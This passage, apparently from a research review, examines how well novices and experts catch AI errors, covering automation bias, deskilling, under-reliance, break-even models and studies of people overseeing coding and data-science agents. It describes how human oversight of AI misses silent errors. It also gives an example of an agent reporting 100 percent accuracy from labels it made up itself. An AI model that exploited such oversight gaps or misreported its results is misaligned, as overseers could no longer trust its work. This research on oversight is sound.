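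The ratio tends to be higher where more of the advice was wrong, possibly because experts who notice several mistakes learn to distrust the AI, while novices who miss them don't. If the AI were seldom wrong, experts would have fewer mistakes to learn from, so the gap might shrink. The six experiments differ in too many other ways to establish this, but it would matter because few people would keep using a system that was wrong half the time. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found more automation bias with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy.

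Screening for rare conditions is different, because most alarms are false even when the system is good. If 2 percent of the people scanned have an aneurysm, the accuracy figures Kim and colleagues cite imply that about nine in ten patients the AI flags don't have one. Radiologists who use such a tool every day would see a higher share of false alarms than those in the experiment did, and the inexperienced ones might learn to discount the AI's alarms.

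In four of the six experiments, the researchers made up the AI's advice. This let them choose which cases the AI got wrong, but the errors may be easier or harder to spot than a real system's. A cancer risk that is off by 33 points or more should look odd to anyone who knows the subject. The wrong eardrum suggestions were given on harder images, where only 41 percent of participants' unaided answers were correct, compared with 67 percent on the rest. Experts have a larger advantage with the first kind of error than with the second. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, treats simulated reading experiments as a "signal" that needs further testing, and concludes that the evidence doesn't establish how large or lasting the harm from relying on AI is.

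Researchers can't randomly assign experience, and it tends to come with other differences. In the aneurysm study, the least experienced radiologists were all women aged 26 to 30 and the most experienced were all men aged 36 to 50. All the advanced residents had completed the breast rotation, so either their seniority or that training could have protected them. The radiographers trusted AI slightly less than the students did from the start, with a mean of 3.9 out of 5 against 4.1. Hedman and colleagues also point out that years of clinical work are not the same as experience with ear infections. If junior staff follow an AI partly because they are used to deferring, teaching them more about the subject would help less than the gaps between experience groups suggest.

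The type of error may also matter. A silent error is more like an AI failing to flag a cancer than raising a false alarm. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study in which the median share of cancers that radiologists detected fell from 71 to 39 percent when the AI wrongly suggested that no cancer was present. The radiologists also spent less time looking at the cancers.

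In the written breast cases, experience made a large difference when a wrong estimate made a malignant case look safer than it was. Early-stage residents' accuracy on the next step fell from 92 to 48 percent, while advanced residents' accuracy went from 88 to 96 percent. Dratsch and colleagues also found a clear effect of experience when the AI made the opposite error and suggested too high a category. Their score for how far radiologists followed the AI averaged 4.0 for the inexperienced, 2.4 for the moderately experienced and 1.2 for the very experienced. Expertise may therefore help against both false reassurance and false alarms, but these experiments can't show which it helps against more.

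## Why does experience not protect fully?

In the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of the cases wrong when the AI was wrong. Psychologists had found a similar weakness in professional pilots 25 years earlier, and newer experiments have found it in teachers and physicians. A few results suggest that computer advice can harm strong performers more than weak ones.

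### Professional pilots

*Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) describes a study in which professional pilots flew simulated flights in a cockpit where computer displays replaced most of the dials. The automation sometimes failed to report a problem and sometimes reported one that did not exist. In one event, a display warned of an engine fire that no other instrument confirmed, and the pilots shut the engine down. When they explained their decisions afterward, they tended to remember other signs of trouble that had never appeared. These memories may have come from their training, since a pilot knows what usually accompanies an engine fire.

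The researchers also made some of the pilots accountable for their performance, which had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whichever group they were in, checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, though this may only mean that careful people also tend to feel responsible. Automation bias also persisted in later simulations with trained two-person crews, some of them students and some professional pilots.

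In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments of this kind and concluded that automation bias affects both novices and experts, and that training and instructions do not prevent it. But the bias need not be equally strong in both groups. If novices followed 80 percent of wrong cues and experts followed 40 percent, both groups would show the bias, with a gap similar to the roughly twofold one that several of the medical experiments found. The pilot experiment can't be used to estimate this gap, because all its participants were professionals.

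### Teachers and physicians

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested whether teachers would correct a mark that was plainly wrong. They showed 1,339 working teachers in Greece a student's exercise with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10 and a list of which of the five answers were right. Each teacher saw either an exercise with four right answers, which deserved an 8 and so was marked too harshly, or one with a single right answer, which deserved a 2 and so was marked too leniently. The researchers also randomly told each teacher that the mark came from either a colleague or an AI grading system. The teachers then gave their own marks.

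A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would have been 3 points off. When the mark was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague ended up 1.38 points off on average, and those who thought it came from an AI ended up 1.58 points off. Adjusting for the teachers' subject, county and personal characteristics raises the difference to 0.30 points (95 percent confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50). Goulas and colleagues report this as a 22 percent larger error, but the unadjusted averages differ by only 14 percent. When the mark was too lenient, the averages were 1.93 points off for the colleague and 1.81 for the AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

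The AI label therefore accounts for only a small part of the teachers' errors. They missed the deserved mark by well over a point whoever had supposedly suggested the 5, although finding it only required counting the right answers and doubling the number. Some may have missed it on purpose, since teachers wrote in comments at the end of the survey that grading should allow for illness, learning difficulties or a hard family life. The experiment had no group that marked without a suggestion, so it can't show how far the 5 itself moved their marks away from the deserved one.

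These teachers had about 20 years in the job on average and were experts by any ordinary standard. Their results show that expertise isn't enough to make people correct a visible error. Expertise may still have helped, because no novices took part for comparison, and they might have done much worse.

Among the teachers, the effect of the AI label on harsh marks did not vary significantly with years of teaching. The effect was larger than average for teachers under 51 (0.46 points), those with a postgraduate degree (0.44), those who taught humanities (0.53) and those who rated their own skill with technology highly (0.49). In the opposite groups, it was small enough to be due to chance. Some of these differences could also be due to chance, since the groups' confidence intervals overlap. But nothing in the data suggests that education or familiarity with technology protected teachers.

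Doctors who had taken a course on AI were also vulnerable to its errors. In a randomized trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, 44 physicians with 20 hours of AI training worked through six invented cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT. The training covered what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output, according to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar, 2025). One group received error-free suggestions, and the other received suggestions in which the researchers had planted clinically significant mistakes. About 70 percent of the physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT, and those who got the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

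*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* compared physicians who received AI advice containing planted errors with physicians who received error-free AI advice. The errors lowered physicians' scores even though they had medical knowledge, recent training in judging a language model's output, and the freedom to ignore it. The trial did not compare either group with physicians working alone, and it can't show whether the training helped, because both groups received it.

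### Can AI hinder stronger performers more?

The most striking evidence comes from an older technology, computer-aided detection software, which places marks called prompts on areas of a mammogram that might show cancer. *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) reanalyzed data from 50 professionals who had each read the same 180 mammograms, 60 of them with cancer, once with prompts and once without. The original study had found no significant effect of the prompts and no evidence that able and less able readers responded differently.

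Povyakalo and colleagues sorted readers by how well they told cancers from healthy cases without prompts, measured as the share of cancers they recalled for further tests minus the share of healthy patients they recalled. They also sorted the cancers by how many readers missed them without prompts. With prompts, the 44 weaker readers detected 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers, but the six strongest readers detected 14.5 points fewer of the 15 difficult ones (confidence interval 3.4 to 25.7 points).

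One explanation is that readers took the absence of a prompt as a sign that no cancer was present. The software correctly marked only 4 of the 15 difficult cancers, so a strong reader who relied on it could miss many that they would have found alone. Weaker readers had fewer correct judgments to lose, as did the students in the eardrum study by Hedman and colleagues. But Povyakalo and colleagues found no statistically significant effect either for cancers the software had marked correctly or for those it had not, so this explanation remains a guess.

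Chance may also explain part of the drop. Six readers and 15 cancers make about 90 decisions, so a drop of 14.5 points is only about 13 decisions. The researchers also separated strong readers from weaker ones after looking at where the effect appeared. The best performers on any one reading will include some who were lucky, and those readers will tend to do worse on another reading, with or without prompts. Without prompts, the six strongest readers found 40 percent of the difficult cancers, compared with 29 percent for everyone else. If that lead were all luck, they would be expected to lose about 11 points on another reading, which is most of the drop.

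Povyakalo and colleagues argue that this problem, known as regression to the mean, had little influence. They note that readers' discriminating ability was not significantly correlated with the share of cancers they detected. But the p-value was 0.08, which is not very reassuring with 50 readers.

Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, showed how much difference regression to the mean can make. They studied 140 radiologists who estimated the probability of 15 findings on chest X-rays, with and without an AI's estimates. When they measured radiologists' unaided skill and their gain from the AI on the same cases, weaker radiologists appeared to gain much more. The relationship was no longer statistically significant when they used separate cases for the two measurements.

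Experience did not predict which radiologists benefited from AI assistance either. Yu and colleagues based their predictions on a combination of years of practice, specialization in chest radiology and experience with AI tools. The group predicted to benefit more reduced its average error by 0.07 points on a 100-point scale, and the other group by 0.09. Radiologists did differ in how much they benefited, but these three factors did not explain the difference. The half who actually benefited most reduced their error by 0.47 points, while the other half's error grew by 0.36.

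These findings concern the AI's net effect, although they are often taken as evidence against a link between expertise and harm from AI errors. Suppose the AI is right nine times out of ten. When it is right, a novice's accuracy rises by 2 points and an expert's by 1. When it is wrong, the novice's accuracy falls by 16 points and the expert's by 7. Both end up 0.2 points more accurate on average, even though each AI error lowers the novice's accuracy by more than twice as much. Yu and colleagues did not report how radiologists with different levels of experience responded to the wrong estimates alone, so their results are compatible with a large difference between experience levels, a small one or none.

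The size of the AI's error mattered a great deal. Radiologists' error fell by 0.7 points on average when the AI's estimate was within 20 points of the truth, but rose by 16.8 points when the estimate was more than 80 points off, which was rare. Estimates that were too high also did more damage overall than estimates that were too low by the same amount. Similarly, the teachers deferred to the AI more when it was too harsh than when it was too lenient. A rule based only on the overseer's experience would not account for these differences.

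Other studies of radiologists disagree about the effect of experience. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, a 2025 systematic review, found several studies in which less experienced readers gained more from AI, but many of the groups it compared contained a single reader. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, a small 2023 mammography experiment, found no difference in average error by experience with mammography or with AI. But average error was poorly suited to the question because overdiagnoses and underdiagnoses cancelled each other out, so two groups could make very different numbers of mistakes and get the same average. The average errors were 0.05 and 0.06 for people with little and much AI experience, with a standard deviation of about 0.8, which is only possible if errors cancel out in this way.

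### Why experts let errors through

People have less reason to watch a system that is usually right. Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency, meaning too little monitoring of automation, occurs when people are also doing other tasks that compete for their attention. An expert who has watched a system succeed hundreds of times may stop checking the instruments that would reveal a failure, and then knowing how to read them doesn't help.

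But moving attention to where it is more useful can't fully explain why people follow an automated aid's wrong advice. In Skitka's simulated aircraft experiment, students with the aid kept the aircraft on target no better than students without it, and they reported just as much effort. They also underrated the aid, estimating that it announced about 81 percent of events when it announced 94 percent, and they underrated its recommendations too. Yet they followed most of the wrong ones. So warning people that a system is fallible may do little if they already believe this and follow its output anyway.

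Checking also costs time, and an expert's time is expensive. Ignoring the possibility of repair, a check is worth its cost if

*p* × *q* × *s* > *k*

where *p* and *s* are again the chance of an error and the harm it does, *q* is the chance that the check would find it and *k* is the cost of checking. Take an invented task with a 2 percent chance of a $1,000 error and a check that lasts 15 minutes. An expert who would find the error 80 percent of the time saves $16 on average by checking, but at $100 an hour the check costs $25. A novice who would find it 30 percent of the time saves $6, and at $20 an hour the check costs $5. On these numbers the novice should check and the expert should not.

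If the AI improves until it errs 1 percent of the time, the novice's saving falls to $3 and neither of them should check. Every remaining error then gets through, however much the overseer knows, so a low catch rate among experts at work needn't reflect a lack of skill. Not checking may be sensible if the overseer bears the loss, but less so if someone else does or if a single error could be catastrophic.

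The effort of checking can't explain everything, though. In Skitka's experiment, participants could spot a wrong recommendation by glancing at a gauge, and the teachers had a list of right and wrong answers in front of them. An agent's work usually takes far longer to verify, because the overseer may have to read several files or repeat a calculation. The effort of checking therefore probably matters more for delegation than it did in these experiments.

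Time pressure makes checking more burdensome, since every minute of it delays something else. A busy expert might therefore accept output that they would question on a quiet day. But the evidence for this is thin. Skitka's gauges returned to normal after ten seconds, and participants in the aircraft identification survey had only a few seconds to look, but neither experiment compared short deadlines with long ones. Goulas and colleagues, whose teachers marked a single exercise, point out that fatigue and time pressure in real grading could make people rely more on AI or trust their own judgment more.

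Experts may also be overconfident, looking less carefully because they assume they would notice anything seriously wrong. The pilots' false memories fit this explanation, because someone who remembers confirming evidence has no reason to doubt the decision. The greater deference among teachers who felt confident with technology fits it too. Both results are only indirect evidence, since neither study measured whether people overestimated their ability to catch errors.

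Goulas and colleagues offer a related explanation, that teachers accepted harsh marks from the AI because they saw it as competent. According to their statistical analysis, perceived competence accounts for about 73 percent of the effect. But teachers rated the AI as less able than the human colleague, whether the mark was harsh or lenient, which is hard to square with that explanation. They also gave these ratings after marking, so the ratings may partly justify decisions they had already made.

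These explanations call for different remedies. An expert who isn't looking for errors might benefit from a well-timed reminder, while one who has decided checking isn't worth the time needs a faster way to check. Neither remedy would do much for an expert who can no longer find the errors.

### Does delegation wear expertise away?

Pilots have worried for decades about losing their skills to automation. In a 1998 Australian government survey, which the Flight Safety Foundation cites, 43 percent of pilots said their manual flying had declined since they began flying highly automated aircraft. For oversight, losing thinking skills may matter more than losing manual ones. Inside Science describes a simulator study in which Stephen Casner and colleagues gave 16 pilots simple instrument failures, such as a faulty airspeed reading. The pilots were fairly good at noticing a problem but worse at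 working out what it was. A single test can't show that their skills had declined, and Casner thought part of the problem was that pilots never learn how to plan an investigation.

Better evidence of decline comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centers did without AI before and after the centers introduced an AI system for detecting growths. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before the introduction and in 22.4 percent of 648 patients after it. All 19 doctors were experienced and had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

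If the AI caused this drop, a few months of using it were enough to make experts noticeably worse at working alone. But the researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use the AI, so changes in patients or workload could also have contributed. The study also doesn't show how long the decline lasts. The worry for oversight is that doctors may lose the skill they need to notice when the AI misses something. Someone who delegates a whole task gets even less practice than a doctor who still holds the instrument and watches the screen. Agents could therefore have a larger effect, though the colonoscopy study did not test this.

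Novices who delegate to AI may never become experts. In Anthropic's experiment *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 mostly junior software engineers to complete tasks with a Python library that was new to them. Those who could use an AI assistant averaged 50 percent on a quiz afterward, compared with 67 percent for those who worked without it. The engineers with AI access finished slightly faster, but the difference was not statistically significant. The gap in scores was widest on questions about debugging, which is much of the work of overseeing an agent's code.

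Participants who asked the assistant to explain ideas tended to score better than those who had it write the code for them. They chose how to use it, so the better scores may partly reflect greater interest in learning. The quiz also came right after the task, so it is unclear whether the gap would persist after people had used the library for a month. Still, the result suggests that experience delegating a kind of task is a poor substitute for experience doing it. Two overseers with five years in the same job could differ greatly in what they can check, depending on how much of the work they did themselves.

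People can also learn an AI's mistakes and may go on making them when they work alone. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (2026) describes experiments in which people classified samples with help from an AI that made systematic errors. A warning that the AI could be wrong reduced this effect. In one experiment, 93 percent of those who were warned later said they had noticed errors, but so did 82 percent of those who were not. The two groups also gave similar estimates of how often the AI was wrong, at 24 and 21 percent.

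Most people who received no warning knew that the AI made mistakes, but knowing this was not enough to protect them. Those who accepted more of its wrong advice also tended to find it more helpful (a correlation of 0.43). An employer who asked overseers how useful they found an agent might therefore get the most favorable answers from the people who had missed the most errors.

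## Can novices be misled more and still do better overall?

An overseer can also do harm by rejecting good work. If an AI is usually right, a novice who accepts nearly everything may end up with more correct results than an expert who catches more of its errors but also discards more of its correct output.

*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) summarizes earlier research in which experts tended to discount even superior advice, while novices tended to follow poor advice. Experienced radiologists, for example, were more likely to ignore correct AI advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis. The participants in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), who were experts at competitive question answering, missed 3.9 percent of their opportunities to benefit from an AI and let it mislead them in 1.7 percent.

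### Tutors who overrode correct suggestions

In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. Effective praise credits the student's effort and is more specific than "good job". After completing a training module on effective praise, everyone judged 20 examples without AI and 80 with suggestions from GPT-4, some with explanations. The researchers chose the examples so that GPT-4 was right 80 percent of the time, though it had been up to 88 percent accurate in their tests.

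| | Tutors | Non-tutors |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments without AI | 69.6% | 71.4% |
| Correct judgments with AI | 71.6% | 75.5% |
| Wrong suggestions followed (over-reliance) | 70% | 80% |
| Correct suggestions rejected (under-reliance) | 18% | 11% |

In every 100 judgments with AI, the non-tutors followed about two more wrong suggestions than the tutors did, but rejected about six fewer correct ones. So they scored four points higher even though the AI's errors misled them more often.

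This doesn't show that knowing more about tutoring made people worse at using the AI. The tutors were no better than the non-tutors at judging praise without the AI, so by that measure they weren't experts at this task. They were also no better at telling good suggestions from bad ones, since the rates in the table give a discrimination score (*d′*) of about 0.4 for both groups. The tutors caught more of the AI's errors because they rejected more suggestions, good and bad. They may have been more confident in their own judgment, but they were also much younger (22 on average, compared with 39).

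People can score higher without getting better at spotting errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants who saw more detailed advice did better only because they accepted more of it, and the AI was right 75 percent of the time.

### Giving the AI too little weight

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found that radiologists did not become more accurate on average when they saw estimates from an AI that was more accurate than 78 percent of them. The 227 radiologists estimated how likely it was that chest X-rays showed various problems. Beforehand, they had seen the AI's test results and 50 examples of its output. Yu and colleagues later reanalyzed this experiment.

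To find out why, the researchers compared the radiologists with someone who combines evidence correctly, giving a weight of 1 both to their own reading and to whatever the AI's estimate adds to it. The radiologists gave their own reading a weight of 0.87 and the AI's estimate only 0.26. These weights apply to the logarithm of the odds, so AI evidence that should have multiplied their estimate of the odds of disease by 10 multiplied it by only about 1.8.

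The radiologists also treated the AI's estimate as independent of their own, although both came largely from the same image. If an ambiguous shadow raises both estimates, the radiologist may count it twice. Double counting can make a decision worse, whereas giving the AI too little weight only wastes information in the researchers' model. Double counting would explain why the AI's estimates helped when the AI was confident that a problem was absent, but did harm when it was unsure.

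All the participants were qualified radiologists, so the experiment can't show whether novices would have given the AI more weight. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky offer a rough comparison in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026). They had about 1,500 American adults judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, and showed them GPT-4o's estimate for each. These participants got 73.5 percent right, almost exactly what they would have scored by always following the AI. They did better than the AI when it was unsure and worse when it was confident.

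These laypeople gave the AI's estimates a weight of 0.8, about three times what the radiologists gave. But they gave their own information a weight of 1.6, so they still relied too little on the AI. They were overconfident. Of the statements they rated as definitely false, 29 percent were true. The researchers suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs are more open to advice but overrate themselves. This is only a hypothesis, since the two experiments used different tasks and AI systems.

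The AI also led people to check less. In a second round of the fact-checking experiment, participants consulted outside sources for 63 percent of statements with the AI's estimates and 69 percent without them. In the first round, they spent about 40 percent less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it was evenly split. Checking less did little damage to their own judgments, and it was a sensible way to save effort because the researchers had adjusted the AI's estimates to match how often it was right. If an agent sounds equally sure of its good and bad work, overseers who check less when it sounds confident will miss more of its errors.

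### Clinicians who kept their first answer

Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini's *Calibrating Reliance* (2026) found that under-reliance was a bigger problem than over-reliance among more than 300 medical professionals in six diagnostic settings. The settings came from the same endoscopy, heart-trace, X-ray and MRI studies that Campagner and colleagues used to measure influence. When the AI disagreed with their first diagnosis, clinicians kept their own 72 percent of the time.

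The pooled results imply that clinicians who were wrong at first stayed wrong about two-thirds of the time after correct advice. Those who were right at first switched to a wrong answer after wrong advice less than a fifth of the time. In the spine X-ray study, by contrast, the seven orthopedists usually accepted correct advice that contradicted them. Overall, accuracy still rose by a few percentage points.

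Cabitza and colleagues also report that only 28 percent of decisions showed "appropriate reliance", but this figure makes the clinicians look worse than they were. When the clinician and the AI were both right from the start, the case counted as appropriate only if the clinician then became more confident, which a clinician who was already fully confident could not do.

The results may also exaggerate how often an overseer would reject an agent's correct work. Clinicians who have just committed to a diagnosis have a reason to defend it. People who delegate usually haven't formed their own answer first, so they are probably less likely to reject correct output and more likely to accept errors.

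### Who gains most from AI help?

Less experienced people often have more to gain from AI because they make more mistakes without it. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* combined results from 13 studies that reported how individual readers performed:

| Reader's experience | Cancers detected, without AI → with AI | Cancer-free cases correctly identified, without AI → with AI |
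|---|---|---|
| Less than 5 years | 62% → 77% | 88% → 91% |
| 5 to 9 years | 63% → 77% | 79% → 89% |
| 10 years or more | 77% → 85% | 88% → 93% |

With AI, the least experienced readers detected as large a share of cancers as the most experienced readers did without it. AI raised the share detected by 15 percentage points for the least experienced readers and 8 for the most experienced. But the estimates are imprecise, and the groups come from partly different sets of studies. *AI-Assisted Fracture Detection in Orthopedic and Trauma Imaging*, a 2026 review, describes a similar pattern for broken bones, with AI narrowing the gap between inexperienced and expert readers but not closing it.

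These net gains conflict with Yu and colleagues' results, in which experience did not predict which radiologists benefited from AI. However, radiologists who performed better without AI also tended to perform better with it.

Novices can gain more from AI help than experts do and still perform worse. In the eardrum study and the written breast cases, the most experienced group did better than the least experienced both when the AI was right and when it was wrong. With rates like those, novices would do worse overall however accurate the AI was. They can do better than experts only if experts reject so much of the AI's correct output that they do worse than novices when it is right.

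### The break-even point

Suppose novices accept 95 percent of an AI's correct output and fix 20 percent of its wrong output, while experts accept 85 percent and fix 50 percent. These numbers are invented. If *a* is the share of tasks the AI gets right, the share that ends up correct is

novices: 0.95*a* + 0.20(1 − *a*)

experts: 0.85*a* + 0.50(1 − *a*)

Compared with the experts, the novices gain 0.10*a* by accepting more correct output and lose 0.30(1 − *a*) by fixing fewer errors. The two are equal when *a* = 0.75, so the novices get more tasks right than the experts when the AI is right more than 75 percent of the time, and fewer when it is right less often.

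This treats all mistakes as equally bad, but rejecting a correct refund claim might waste a few minutes of someone's time, while approving a payment to the wrong account could cost thousands of dollars. If an uncorrected AI error is ten times as severe in the harm model as a rejected correct output, the groups tie when 0.10*a* = 10 × 0.30(1 − *a*), which gives *a* ≈ 0.97. If it is a hundred times as severe, they tie at about 0.997.

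The next table uses the same invented rates. A rejected correct output counts as one unit of loss, and an uncorrected error counts as ten.

| Tasks the AI gets right, out of 100 | Correct results: novices | Correct results: experts | Cost: novices | Cost: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 65.0 | 71.0 | 323.0 | 209.0 |
| 75 | 76.3 | 76.3 | 203.8 | 136.3 |
| 90 | 87.5 | 81.5 | 84.5 | 63.5 |
| 99 | 94.3 | 84.7 | 13.0 | 19.9 |

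When the AI is right 90 percent of the time, the novices get six more tasks right than the experts, but their errors cost a third more. An employer who looked only at average accuracy would therefore prefer the novices, while an insurer who paid for the damage from rare, severe errors would prefer the experts.

Average accuracy can even make oversight look pointless. With the agent still right 90 percent of the time, someone who accepted everything unchecked would get 90 tasks right, more than either group. But the ten uncorrected errors would cause 100 units of harm, also more than either group's total. In the tutoring study, both groups likewise scored below the 80 percent they would have reached by following every suggestion.

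At the rates in that study, tutors and non-tutors would do equally well with an AI that was about 58 percent accurate, well below the 80 percent accuracy that participants saw. But if following a wrong suggestion did more than about three times as much damage as rejecting a correct one, the tutors would do better at 80 percent. The tutors were no better at recognizing errors, so the non-tutors could probably have achieved much the same result by being more cautious.

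As AI improves, novices will have higher average accuracy than experts on more tasks, and any overseer will find it harder to raise that average. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that if GPT-5.6 Sol replaced GPT-4o in their fact-checking task, even the best division of work between people and the AI would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone. That estimate gives every error the same weight, so it doesn't show whether people are worth keeping to catch the most harmful ones.

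### When the argument fails

The break-even calculation assumes the AI is equally accurate for novices and experts. This assumption is reasonable when everyone sees the same X-ray and the same suggestion, but an agent may err more often when it works from a novice's instructions.

Under the invented rates, if the agent is right 90 percent of the time for experts, novices get more tasks right than experts only if it is right more than 82 percent of the time for them. At the same ten-to-one cost ratio, novices have lower costs only if the agent is right more than about 93 percent of the time for them, which is more often than for experts. The gap in verified success between novices and more expert users of Claude Code suggests that the agent's accuracy could differ greatly between the two groups, though this evidence is indirect.

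The calculation also keeps each group's behavior fixed. Experts who found that they were rejecting too much good work might accept more of it. If they accepted 95 percent of correct output and still fixed half of the errors, they would do better than the novices at any AI accuracy below 100 percent. But they might accept more by checking less, and then they would also fix fewer errors.

Finally, most of these experiments allow only yes or no answers, so anyone who rejects a wrong answer automatically gives the right one. By contrast, a novice who realizes that an agent's tax return is wrong may not know how to fix it. An expert who wrongly rejects a good return can still prepare a correct one by hand, although this wastes time. Counting correct judgments may therefore overstate both how many errors novices can fix in delegated work and how much experts lose by being too suspicious.

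## Do experts catch more of an agent's errors?

Experts probably catch more of an agent's errors than non-experts do, but they still miss many. In the two experiments closest to real delegation, people who knew the subject missed fewer of an agent's silent errors than people who didn't. The most knowledgeable group missed 43 percent of them in one experiment and 67 percent in the other. Both experiments were small, and a larger one with a simpler task found no effect of expertise.

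### What changes when the AI does the work

An agent's overseer usually has much more to review than a radiologist comparing a wrong suggestion with one image. In *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses*, Hugie, Hatscher and colleagues (2026) watched ten biologists use Anthropic's Claude Science agent to analyze tissue images. The biologists sent 100 messages. The agent replied with 1,180, and a second AI that reviewed its work added 400. Eight of the ten biologists had trouble following what the agent was doing.

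The error may also be in a step the overseer never examines. An agent comparing flight prices might pick the wrong month early on and do everything after that correctly. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes tests with agents that operate a computer, in which people missed small but important errors in long records of the agent's actions. They could also rely on a wrong result too readily if the overall process looked reasonable.

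Finally, most overseers have no answer of their own to compare with the agent's. A data scientist in the study by Ma and colleagues preferred to explore the data before using the AI, explaining, "If you start with the AI, you keep relying on it."

These changes should make errors harder for anyone to catch, but their effect on the gap between novices and experts is less clear. The gap could widen, because experts know better where to look in a long record, or it could narrow, if there is so much to read that experts give up looking.

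### Where programmers' checks broke down

Dissanayake and colleagues gave 36 people six short Python tasks each and had a coding agent write the programs. For each person, the agent's code was correct in two tasks, contained a silent error in two and visibly failed in two. Participants had to get the code to pass automatic checks, which they were told covered only basic functionality. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs and question the agent, and they moved on when they were satisfied.

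Beginners fixed 17 percent of silent errors, intermediate programmers fixed 39 percent, and advanced programmers fixed 57 percent. Beginners were not correspondingly less confident. People who often delegated long tasks to AI were no more thorough than the others and fixed no more errors. One participant, who had accepted the code after running the tests, admitted, "I understood the expected output but not all of the implementation."

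In one task, the program had to add up a member's charges, leaving out cancelled ones and subtracting refunds. The agent's code did not subtract refunds, so someone who paid $50 and got $50 back would still have a total of $50 instead of zero. The automatic checks did not reveal this, and neither would rerunning the example in the brief. A careful person might test a cancelled charge, but the code handled those correctly. To find the error, the overseer had to test a refund or read the code that dealt with refunds.

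Nine of the 12 people who got the refund error fixed it, more than in any other task. In the hardest task, the agent had to merge overlapping classes in a timetable, but it also merged back-to-back classes, such as one ending at 10:00 and another starting at 10:00. Only one person in 12 fixed that. Perhaps the refund error was easier because everyone knows what a refund should do, whereas testing exact boundaries is a habit people pick up from programming.

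Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far people got in each of the 71 tasks with a silent error and a recorded outcome:

| How far the overseer got | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the error | 35 |
| Recognized the error | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

People fixed two more errors without a targeted check, bringing the total fixed to 28. The largest drop was between checking anything at all and checking something relevant. In 23 tasks, people did only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or telling the agent to "check" its code. In another five, they produced output that revealed the error but didn't realize what it meant. Knowledge should help at both points, because choosing a test requires some idea of what could go wrong, and interpreting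 the result requires knowing what it should have been. But the researchers did not report these stages by skill level, so it's unclear where beginners fell behind.

Some of the relevant skill may be quick to learn. Participants fixed 28 percent of silent errors in the first three tasks and 51 percent in the last three, after seeing how their first solutions had done. This improvement is larger than the gap between intermediate and advanced programmers. Participants targeted their checks better but didn't check more often. By then, though, they also had reason to suspect that the experiment contained traps, and people at work usually have no such reason.

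### Label leakage

Unlike Dissanayake and colleagues, who planted errors, Ma and colleagues chose a task in which the agent tended to make a serious error by itself. Their 20 participants all had 30 minutes to do the assignment described earlier, predicting which employees would leave a company, with GitHub Copilot running Claude Sonnet 4.6. The company that had used this assignment in hiring gave applicants several days.

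The error was the one in the designer's notebook, where the agent predicted labels that it had made up from the same data. This is a form of label leakage, which means that information about the answer gets into the model's inputs. Suppose the agent labels people as leavers if they work more than ten late hours a week and spend fewer than five hours in meetings. Here are six invented employees:

| Employee | Late hours | Meeting hours | Agent's label | Model's prediction | What really happened |
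|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 3 | Left | Left | Stayed |
| B | 14 | 4 | Left | Left | Left |
| C | 2 | 10 | Stayed | Stayed | Left |
| D | 11 | 12 | Stayed | Stayed | Stayed |
| E | 3 | 2 | Stayed | Stayed | Left |
| F | 1 | 8 | Stayed | Stayed | Stayed |

The model matches all six labels, so the agent can report 100 percent accuracy. But the model is right about only three of the six people, no better than tossing a coin. Testing it on people left out of its training data, as data scientists normally do, wouldn't reveal these errors, because the agent labeled those people by the same rule.

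If the agent creates the labels by combining late hours and meetings into a "risk score", removing the score from the inputs does little to fix the problem as long as the hours and meetings remain. The graders did accept models that used earlier weeks to predict a later one. To notice the problem, an overseer has to be suspicious of the high accuracy or compare the step that creates the labels with the step that selects the inputs.

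### How novices and experts worked

Ma and colleagues counted the eight people with the highest self-rated data-science scores as experts and the other twelve as novices. Ten of the novices left model building to the agent, compared with three of the experts. Half of the novices began by pasting in the brief. Four of the experts instead explored the data, broke the task into parts, directed the agent's choice of method and criticized its output.

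The novices finished more of the task. Half of them ended up with a notebook that ran from start to finish and showed example results, compared with two of the eight experts. But the experts understood more of what they had made. They averaged 51 percent on questions about their model and its data, while novices averaged 22 percent. Four of seven experts could explain which inputs their model used, compared with one of ten novices.

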